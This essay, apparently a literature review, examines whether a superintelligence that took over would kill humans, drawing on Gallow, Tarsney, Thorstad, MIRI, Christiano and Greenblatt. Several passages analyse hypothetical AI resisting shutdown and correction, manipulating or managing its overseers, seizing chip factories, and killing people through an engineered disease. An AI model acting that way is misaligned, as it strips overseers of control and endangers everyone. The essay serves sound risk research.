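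If a machine with unknown goals can accept only one of five offers, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability that it turns down the first day's offer to wait for a better one is four-fifths. With a hundred offers, the probability is 99%. If the first offer is shutdown and the others are things the machine could do if it kept running, most such machines will decline to shut down, even though none has survival as a final goal.

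The preference for waiting weakens when waiting is risky. Suppose each machine is equally likely to value an offer at any number between 0 and 1, and that turning down the first offer carries a one-in-four risk of ending up with nothing, which it values at 0. The best of the four later offers is worth four-fifths on average, and the risk reduces this to three-fifths. The machine therefore waits only if it values the first offer at less than three-fifths, which has a probability of 60%. At a risk of three in eight, it is as likely to take the first offer as to wait.

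The waiting game is a version of one in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), where the philosopher Gallow argues that instrumental convergence is mostly false. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that no possible future is more likely to please her than any other, and that how much she likes one future is independent of how much she likes another. Gallow proves that she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as exterminating humanity and dancing the Macarena.

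When Sia has three or more options, the odds can become uneven, and Gallow finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that give her more choices later, and keeping her present desires. To see why she tends to keep her desires, suppose she can either keep them and choose later between two outcomes, or change them in a way that commits her to a single outcome. She will change them only if she prefers that outcome to both of the others, which happens about one time in three.

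He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Even a bias towards having more future choices is different from a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, the bias can favour pulling the trigger.

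Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but not at all likely to do either.

This result depends on sampling Sia's desires at random, which means that her opinion of a future with a million paperclips has no bearing on her opinion of one with a million and one. Developers would rarely train a system to pursue a goal like that. A company that wants sales generally wants more sales, and extra resources usually help with goals of this kind. Gallow's calculation therefore probably understates how attractive resources would be to the machines people build. But a defender who makes this reply is no longer making a claim about almost any goal. The case then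 depends on which goals training tends to produce, and Gallow himself concludes that the danger has to be studied empirically.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even the claim that rational agents will keep their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent has not failed to do anything its goals require. This may be right about what rationality strictly requires. But a machine that plans ahead compares possible futures using the goals it has when it chooses, so it will usually favour a future in which it keeps pursuing them.

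Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis by defining power precisely. Each plan available to an agent gives certain probabilities to the possible outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of these probabilities. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to reach it.

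On this definition, survival usually counts as power. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. A surviving agent could get much the same outcome by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney's agents care only about outcomes. Gallow does not reach the same result, because his Sia may care about the choice itself and might prefer shutting down to sitting idle even if everything else turned out the same.

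Tarsney also shows that the thesis predicts little when options involve trade-offs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and a machine can choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a sixth. A machine that likes every outcome but one should choose the first, while a machine that likes only one outcome should choose the second, which gives that outcome a chance of a half rather than a third. Nobody can say which kind a machine would count as more power without knowing something about its goals.

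The difficulty largely disappears for a machine with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to want such power, unless it expects to do very well anyway or the attempt would greatly set back its goals. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world of many strong competitors, where trying to seize power is risky. The size of the intelligence gap therefore matters, because a machine slightly better than the best experts would probably face the trade-offs, while one more capable than all of humanity might not.

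### Why people would count as a threat

One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they would all give way if anyone asked for something else, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. People would not give way so easily over the fate of the planet, and they could try to switch off a machine or change its goals.

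Clark argues that the possibility of being overridden by people gives a machine an expected loss. If the machine estimates a 5% chance of an override, and an override would prevent 80% of what it would otherwise achieve, it should expect to lose 4%. The size of the loss varies, but almost any goal produces some loss, provided that the machine regards the goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Clark uses this argument to reply to Gallow, since it does not depend on a random sample of desires. A machine that was unsure whether it had the right goal might value human control, because an override would be evidence that it was making a mistake.

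But although what the machine loses under human control gives it an incentive to weaken that control, the incentive doesn't determine what it will do. Clark concedes that the machine will leave human control in place if every way of weakening it would hinder the machine's goals more than help them. The machine could also use gentler methods than removing people, such as behaving so well that nobody wanted to override it, making itself indispensable, or influencing the few people who control the switch. Clark argues that even a machine whose goal was human welfare might manage its overseers in these ways, since doing so need not make anyone worse off.

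MIRI adds that humans could threaten even a machine far too strong for them to control, because they could build another superintelligence with different goals, and that one might be a serious rival. Soares thought it would probably be easier for a machine to take people apart than to protect everything it built from whatever they created next.

The risk that people could build a rival machine is a good reason for a superhuman machine to take power away from them, but a weaker reason to kill them. Nobody can train a frontier AI system without large data centres full of advanced chips, and only a few factories make those chips. A machine that controlled the factories and data centres would remove most of the threat without harming eight billion people. People would still lose control of their future, but they would go extinct only if the machine also had a use for the resources they live on,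 or if killing them were easier than watching them.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

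Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even the second half of Bostrom's statement falls well short of establishing catastrophe. Most people pursue money to some degree, but far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. A defender of the catastrophe argument has to show that machines would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humans would permanently lose theirs.

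Alexander Turner and colleagues offered the best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking in 2021. Their agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and they consider the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. Suppose one move opens up a copy of every option that another move does, plus others. They proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many assignments favour the move with more options as favour the other. Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, so more assignments tend to favour avoiding it than entering it.

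Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it predicts behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. Developers could then make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. It seems much more plausible that a capable agent would see all the sheep-counting as more or less the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

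The theorem also leaves out how an agent gets its values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime increases the number of ways to reshuffle his values so that they favour wrongdoing, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly answered this objection in 2023 by considering only goals compatible with an agent's training. According to Clark, they argued that an agent with such a goal would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They derived this result but did not test it on trained systems.

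Thorstad's bank example is weaker against the argument from indifference than it first appears. He says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An indifferent machine has none of these values by definition, so if it could get away with the robbery, only a lack of interest in the money would stop it. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that machines will be indifferent. Thorstad also argues for that doubt directly, pointing out that any system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but far from willing to disempower humanity.

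In an example of Russell's, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence with that sole aim and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI's general reply to such evidence is that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. The exchange does show that the model could see the problem with taking the aim literally, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do when acting rather than answering a question.

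### One goal or many

So far both sides have mostly assumed an agent that ranks every outcome and always picks the best one available. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that intelligence works like this. Animals evolved many partly independent mechanisms for rejecting bad options, such as pain, fear and disgust at bitter food, and humans have added social norms. These mechanisms often conflict, which he considers a strength because each limits the excesses of the others.

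Heylighen argues that a mind with one overriding goal would also have too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world doesn't limit moves or turns in this way. A machine that tried to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds as well as people, and would never run out of obstacles to consider.

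In his view, language models avoid this problem because they have learned from human writing what is relevant, and have picked up human values along with it. Their goals come from their users, and they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

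However, his chess example undermines his argument. Stockfish, a leading chess program, examines only a minute fraction of those sequences and still beats every human player. A machine would not need a complete list of obstacles to deal with the largest ones, just as road builders do not need a list of the insects in a meadow. People have many competing values, and they still destroyed the monarch's milkweed. A mixture of goals protects humans only if it includes a concern for humans that is strong enough to prevail.

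Heylighen's point about human writing is better, because it suggests where such concern might come from. But developers also reward models for results, besides training them to predict text, and Heylighen accepts that systems trained with such rewards exploit loopholes their designers never intended.

Grace raises a more practical doubt about single-minded machines. No physical system can calculate the best action in every situation, so real systems only approximate the ideal, and some come much closer than others. She imagines a series of machines for keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The first is an ordinary thermostat, and one near the other end buys research, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire to keep the temperature right. A business might want something cleverer than the thermostat, but it is unlikely to want a system that builds a mining empire. If strongly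 goal-directed systems tend to cause expensive surprises, customers have a reason to prefer less goal-directed ones. An AI could help run Walmart profitably by planning ahead and forecasting sales, without looking for ways to manipulate everybody's brains.

MIRI replies that long and difficult tasks require persistence, because plans go wrong and a system has to notice obstacles, find ways around them and keep going. The chess program Stockfish does this. If an opponent spoils one plan, it finds another, and it captures pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates them. Similarly, if a machine's task is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall would be. MIRI expects developers to build persistence into their systems because customers will pay for it, and the same persistence would make a system resist people who tried to stop or correct it.

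This is a convincing reason to expect persistent machines, but a less convincing reason to expect machines that never have enough. A builder may overcome every difficulty in putting up a house and still stop when it is finished. Bostrom's 2014 book partly answers this with the example of a machine whose task is to make exactly a million paperclips. The machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. But it would do this only if it valued removing the last trace of doubt, and a system that stopped once it had very probably made a million would not need the rest of the planet. Grace's objection seems right here. The pressures towards goal-directed machines are real, but nobody has measured how strong they are or how strong they would have to be to cause a disaster.

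### Whether the machine could do it

An indifferent machine endangers humanity only if it can take what it needs for its goals. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never rest and think ten thousand times as fast as people, doing nearly two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make shopping a hundred times faster. But space probe designers already get by with few full tests because they plan carefully and run simulations. A fast mind could work this way on every project and favor very small machines or engineered microbes, which it could test quickly. It could also hide its abilities and prepare several attempts at once, since only one would have to succeed.

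Heylighen doubts that extra thinking would help a machine that much. Societies, markets and the weather are hard to predict because reliable information about them is scarce, and more computing power does not supply it. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could foresee everything. It matters less to whether a machine could win a conflict, since generals have won wars without being able to predict the weather very well. The machine would only have to do better than opponents who face the same uncertainty and think more slowly, though it would also need some physical means of acting. How quickly it could get those means is much harder to judge than how quickly it could think.

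### How much depends on indifference

The premise that the machine gives human welfare no weight matters most, because if it holds, the other premises can be quite modest. To a completely indifferent machine, even ten days of sunlight is worth collecting if doing so takes fewer resources than it yields. A machine that cared about people a little would need a much larger gain before it harmed them, and the small biases that Gallow found might never produce a gain that large. Soares agrees that a machine which valued humans enough would not kill them.

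The orthogonality thesis implies that a very intelligent machine could be indifferent to people, but not that one probably will be, so it does not establish this premise. MIRI, whose research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon, therefore argues from how training works. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads them to invent junk food. Training might likewise give a machine goals that it pursued in ways that pleased its developers for a while, but not later. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers do not get the goals they train for.

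The comparison with evolution is much better evidence that a machine's goals would be somewhat wrong than that they would leave people out altogether. Evolution did not make humans want as many descendants as possible, but it made most of them love their children. Grace makes a similar point about image models, which learn human faces with small errors but hardly ever leave out the nose. If machines learn human values about as well, they might have a distorted concern for people rather than none.

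Soares's post also contains a reply to this. A machine that liked having people around would keep them only if it liked them more than anything else it could make from the same material. Someone with a sweet tooth can be happy with an artificial sweetener, and a machine with a distorted liking for people might prefer an artificial substitute for them. The worry is then about a distorted preference rather than indifference, and it depends on how large the distortion is, which none of these arguments provides a way to measure.

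## Whether keeping humans alive would be cheap or useful enough

Even a machine that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive if doing so took almost none of its resources, and one that didn't care about them at all might still do so if they were useful to it. These possibilities depend on how many resources humans would need and what they could offer in return.

### The price of sunlight

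Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. How much energy would it give up by leaving a gap for light to reach Earth?

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, about 150 billion metres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share of the light is therefore:

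πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) compared this to expecting money from the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is about $77, which he could easily afford to send a stranger but won't.

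Several commenters disliked the example. Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. One commenter thought he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species, which is closer to the situation humans would be in. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already have, which is usually easier to grant than a gift.

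Yudkowsky narrowed his claim in a later note, saying he was refuting only the idea that the size of the solar system would protect people even if the machine didn't care about them. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he does depends far more on whether he wants to than on how rich he is. Yudkowsky added that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do it in a much smaller solar system than ours.

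He is right that a completely indifferent machine would not keep humans alive just because doing so took few resources. But the amount still matters for every other machine, because when fewer resources are needed, a weaker wish to keep humans alive is enough.

The machines would probably lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on keeping AI systems under control, argues that delay would be the main loss, though slowing industrial growth enough to keep people alive would probably set the machines back less than a month. A delay matters to an ambitious machine because the universe is expanding, and some distant galaxies would move out of reach in that time. Greenblatt estimates that the machines would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually get.

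Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would take even fewer resources. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take the least, which he thinks could be about a trillionth. So the fewer resources a machine devoted to keeping humans alive, the less the result might resemble what most people mean by that.

### Comparative advantage

A machine that didn't care about people might still trade with them. The usual argument comes from the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

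Yudkowsky illustrates the theory with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants thirty hot dogs and thirty buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. But Freedonia's lead is much bigger in buns than in hot dogs, so it can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, then swap 30 of the buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Both countries then get everything they wanted, with Freedonia working 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

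Freedonia gains one hour from this trade. If it could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's fields, it would do better to seize them. Ricardo's theory assumes that both countries will continue to exist and keep what they own. Yudkowsky points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, trade with the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

A worker can lose out in a similar way without any violence. If a computer can do someone's job for ten cents a day, nobody will pay a person more than that to do it. The employer and the worker could both gain from a deal at nine cents, but if a day's food costs three dollars, the worker will starve. The resources that go into that food could run thirty of these computers, so a machine that owned the farm would get more done by building a data centre there.

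The ten-cent figure is invented, but economists have reached the same general result with proper models. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to do the same job, measured by what those resources could otherwise produce. Wages could be high if replacing a person's work took a lot of valuable computing. He also expects that some work might be left to people, but only work that growth does not depend on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that pay could fall below what it takes to stay alive.

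Neither outcome contradicts Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory is about who should do which task to get the most output, not whether the pay is enough to live on. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though they, like everyone else, have a comparative advantage in something.

The horses that tractors replaced are the standard example of this. They could still pull a plough, but a tractor could do it for less than the cost of their feed and stabling. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of the cropland harvested in the United States grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers later found other uses for that land.

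Critics of the comparison between people and horses say that horses provided little except muscle power, which an engine replaces almost perfectly, whereas people can move into work that machines do badly. This is a good reply as long as such work exists, but it is much weaker if a machine outdoes people at everything, including whatever they might retrain for.

A more relevant difference between people and horses is that horses owned nothing. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation. They still expect most people to be much better off, because people also have income from investments. In the example above, a worker who owned the farm could rent it to the machine and buy food with the rent. People who own little would need help from those who own more. The arrangement also depends on machines respecting property they could take.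 In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says an economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". If he is right, owners could not protect their property by threatening to stop work.

### Trading with ants

Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, points out that ants could do many jobs people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into cracks. Grace therefore thinks uselessness doesn't explain why people don't trade with ants, a comparison often used to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people.

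She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and that $5 might be enough to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than 50 grams. So the ants could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

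She thinks people can't make the deal because they can't explain it to the ants, who may not have the memory to keep a promise anyway. Even very little communication would make both sides better off. For example, if people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the kitchen, they would have less reason to poison them. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not stop them from trading.

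Grace acknowledges that the main weakness in her comparison is that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas machines may eventually be able to do everything people do. Humans would then be less useful to machines than talking ants would be to humans. She replies that machines might become very powerful well before that point, and that people could remain useful in some niches for a while.

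Even if people were useless to a machine, they could offer to get out of its way, but the offer would be worth no more to the machine than the effort and resources needed to remove them by force. A homeowner might give ants a good deal of honey to leave if that avoided calling an exterminator. As machines got better at removing people, they would have less reason to offer people anything to move.

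*Comparative advantage and AI* includes a similar argument that people would happily make agreements with mosquitoes if mosquitoes could keep them. The reply there is that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if they could trade with them. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that a machine stops trading with a person once it can rearrange that person's atoms into a better trading partner.

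One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that this leaves out most of the drawbacks for the machine. People would fight hard against being taken apart. The machine would also have to overcome any laws and norms that protected them, and other AI systems might stop trusting it. Since a human body contains nothing that a machine couldn't find elsewhere, the gain might not justify even a little trouble. Another commenter replied that people can't fight a threat they don't notice in time, such as an engineered disease that spreads around the world before anyone has symptoms.

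Whether a machine would have enough reason to keep humans alive probably depends on how much more intelligent it is than we are. A machine slightly better than the best human experts would use up a lot of resources in a war with humanity and would struggle to run its factories without human workers, so it would have good reasons to trade. A machine more capable than all of humanity might have neither problem. Trade could therefore protect people early on and later stop protecting them, perhaps without much warning.

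### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote a long reply to Soares's post. He guessed that a machine would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. If so, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more to the machine than the resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and people spend far more than that on wildlife, on strangers and on gods whose existence they doubt.

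Soares argued that killing people would be easier than guarding against whatever machine they built next. Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with almost all of Christiano's reply, answered that guarding people would also take few resources. Even if a superintelligent society kept several AI police officers for every human, the officers would use far less than a trillionth of its resources.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) collects much of the later debate. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean helping weak creatures get what they want, just because they exist and want it. He thinks people devote more than a millionth of their resources to this. By that estimate, a machine that devoted less than a trillionth of its resources to it would be over a million times less kind than people are.

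Humans are only one example, and Yudkowsky listed about ten things that happened to make them kind, such as needing to trade favours and understanding others by imagining being them. He concluded that machines were very unlikely to turn out the same way. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion, because if so many separate causes can produce some kindness, other minds will probably have a few causes of their own. For example, developers train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for treating users well. But Christiano found one opposing argument convincing. Evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

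Soares answers that a little kindness could take too many forms, most of which would go badly for people. A machine might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people could use them without ruining their lives. Or it might want to improve people first. Soares says he might pay five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He suspects that most people would treat a young alien species the same way, and that a machine with power over humans would have its own improvements in mind.

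Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help like this. If they see that a creature hates what they are doing for it, they try something else, and they don't need a complete theory of its wishes to avoid killing it. That seems right about killing, but it is less reassuring about slow change, because Soares was more worried about people who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that a machine with more or less random goals would keep existing people around and warp them, rather than kill them.

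A billionth is also larger than it sounds. If a machine could reach several billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be several galaxies. A machine that valued every extra galaxy as much as the first would spare Earth only if it preferred eight billion humans to everything it could do with those galaxies. Losing those galaxies would matter less to a machine whose other desires were nearly satisfied by then. Christiano's argument is more convincing if machines have many separate desires, as people do, than if they have one desire that is never satisfied.

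Greenblatt gives other reasons why a slight concern for humans might not save anyone. The machine could be impatient. If it preferred things now to things later by as much as 10% a year, it would lose about 0.8% of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is roughly eight million times as much as a billionth. Several machines might also be racing each other, and any that slowed down for humans would lose a large share to the rest. Or the machine might never get around to saving humans, since large organisations are bad at looking after things they care about only very slightly, even when doing so would take few resources.

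He thinks there is about an 85% chance that machines would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. That gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and saves people. One reader of the post accepted the reasoning but put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. This reader argued that a machine trained well enough to care about actual humans probably wouldn't have taken over, and that one that did take over would more likely want crude simulated people who praised it all day. Using 12.5%, the midpoint of the reader's range, lowers the 70% to 10%. His optimism therefore depends mostly on a guess about what machines will want, which nobody has yet found a way to test.

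### Science and other powerful beings

Shulman pointed out that a machine could have reasons to keep humans alive even if it did not care about them. Humans might be useful for science or for trade with others, and the machine could not be sure how other powerful beings would react if it killed humans.

Humans would interest a superhuman machine scientifically because they would be the only species known to have built one. Studying them might help it predict what other civilisations would build. But if its records were good enough, it would have little scientific reason to keep humans alive. In a satirical reply to one of Yudkowsky's critics, a future AI called GPT-100 decides that simulated humans would suit its research better than real ones.

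The reaction of other powerful beings might protect humans better. A machine that spread through space might one day meet aliens, or machines that aliens had built, and would want them to trust it. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked instead whether Arnault would kill his own mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. They would presumably be less willing to do business with him afterwards. The aliens might also care about humans and offer the machine something in exchange for them.

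Soares and Yudkowsky take this last idea fairly seriously, but in their version the machine stores scans of people's brains and sells them to aliens much later. Soares counts this as everyone dying, since the machine would destroy people's bodies, and a copy of someone's brain might or might not wake up in an alien zoo.

Christiano and Greenblatt also consider deals between parties that never meet, where each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, if humans kept control of their future, they could create simulations in which machines believed they had defeated humanity, then reward the machines that treated the simulated humans well. A machine that had actually defeated humanity would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. If keeping humans alive took only a billionth of its resources, even a small chance of a reward might be reason enough to do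 it.

Soares wrote that a related theory of cooperation between distant strangers had looked like "mumbojumbo" every time he tried to study it closely. The LessWrong editor Oliver Habryka thought this kind of bargaining was a better argument for survival than kindness, but somewhat circular, because humans have something to offer only if there was a real chance that they would solve alignment and keep control. Other beings might also bargain for the opposite treatment, and nobody knows how many there are of either kind. This makes it hard to give these arguments much weight in either direction. Greenblatt does give them some weight, which is one reason his estimates are not higher.

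### Extinction, mass death and survival without power

At least three different things could happen to humans after machines took over, though people in this debate often speak only of humans being killed or spared. Every human could die, billions could die in the struggle for control and leave survivors, or most people could live on with no say in their future. If keeping humans alive takes few resources, extinction is less likely, but this does much less to prevent the struggle and doesn't give the survivors any power.

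Speed matters more when machines are competing with each other. Industrialising a few days faster would gain machines as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but one machine that is a few days ahead of its rivals might end up with most of the resources. For this reason, Christiano thought war between powerful AI systems was the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. He also worried that weaker systems might kill large numbers of people to carry out a threat, or because they had no safer way to stay in control. Machines might also have goals that left no room for people, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He considered all of these more likely than death from complete indifference. Soares expects less fighting because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

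Christiano and Greenblatt have put numbers on these outcomes, all of which assume that a takeover has already happened:

| Source | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, and about a 33% chance of extinction |
| Greenblatt, later edit | About a 40% chance that more than half of people die, and a 20% chance that more than 99% do |
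| Greenblatt, September 2025 | About half of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |

The 2025 estimate that half of people would die on average combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance of another outcome, in which about 35% die on average. Greenblatt attributes most of the risk of extinction to industrial expansion, which he thinks has a 15% chance of killing everyone. He puts the risk of extinction from machines that actively want people dead at 4%. If industry doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with only a 5% chance that it kills them all.

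He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and his estimates have changed considerably in two years without much new evidence. The estimates are best read as showing which steps in the argument he doubts. Soares has not worked out a comparable figure, but he once wrote that he wasn't sure whether he would go above 90% confidence that a machine's version of kindness would leave people dead.

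Part of their remaining disagreement comes from what they count as death. Greenblatt includes people whom a machine changes so much against their will that they are effectively someone else, but not people who agree to become software. Soares includes cases where the machine replaces humanity with an improved imitation. Survivors' lives might range from a comfortable retirement to something worse than death, and one of Yudkowsky's readers complained that people who expect machines to keep humans alive rarely mention the worse outcome.

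Shulman thought honesty required distinguishing death from powerlessness. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that researchers should tell people everyone will almost certainly die only if that is true, just as climate activists should not say that missing the next emissions target will kill everybody. Soares replied that every plausible future he saw for humanity after a takeover involved something he would call death.

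Christiano thinks that arguing that death is certain rather than 50% likely adds little to the case for preventing a takeover. Greenblatt, who gives the more hopeful estimates, said it would be "totally insane to depend on" humans being kept alive.

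## Whether higher intelligence would bring moral concern for humans

Estimates of how many people would survive a takeover depend heavily on whether machines would care about humans at all. Some philosophers think being intelligent might itself lead machines to care. People came to see slavery as wrong partly by thinking about it, and a mind that could think much better might see more clearly that humans matter.

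Higher intelligence would protect people only if it led a superintelligence to discover that humans matter morally and then to act on that discovery. A superintelligence could make the discovery and not act on it, just as many burglars know that theft is wrong and still steal.

### Bostrom's case for the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which implies that a machine could be brilliant without caring about anyone. Bostrom defends it mainly by defining intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A navigation app can find the fastest route to a casino as well as to a hospital, and improving the app won't make it favor either destination. Similarly, a machine could use any amount of planning skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

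Nick Bostrom allows some exceptions to his claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal in memory, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns against treating people as a guide to all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. If intelligent people tend to share certain moral feelings, that may be because they are human, not because they are intelligent.

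Some philosophers object that certain beliefs motivate by themselves, so that anyone who truly believed cruelty was wrong would want to avoid it. David Hume denied this, arguing that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom's thesis fits well with Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might even work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

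The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he suffers on Tuesdays like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. In the same way, a machine might plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty lets people see that pain on a Tuesday matters as much as pain on any other day, or that humans matter.

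### Whether a superintelligence would find moral truth

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, a better reasoner might find more moral truths, just as a better mathematician finds more theorems. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that a person raised by their parents to count sand could ask whether this was worth doing and then stop. They see no reason why a machine with far more general intelligence could not do the same.

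They argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its defenders say that a machine could escape human control, they mean something like human intelligence, only greater, which would include the ability to question one's goals. When they say that the machine could have any goal, they mean only skill at reaching whatever goal it already has.

This ambiguity is real, but a machine might be dangerous without questioning its goals. Müller and Cannon use the example of AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. A machine that could outmanoeuvre humanity would have to understand people, including how they think about right and wrong. But it could understand their values without sharing them, as a good poker player can predict what an opponent wants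 without wanting it too.

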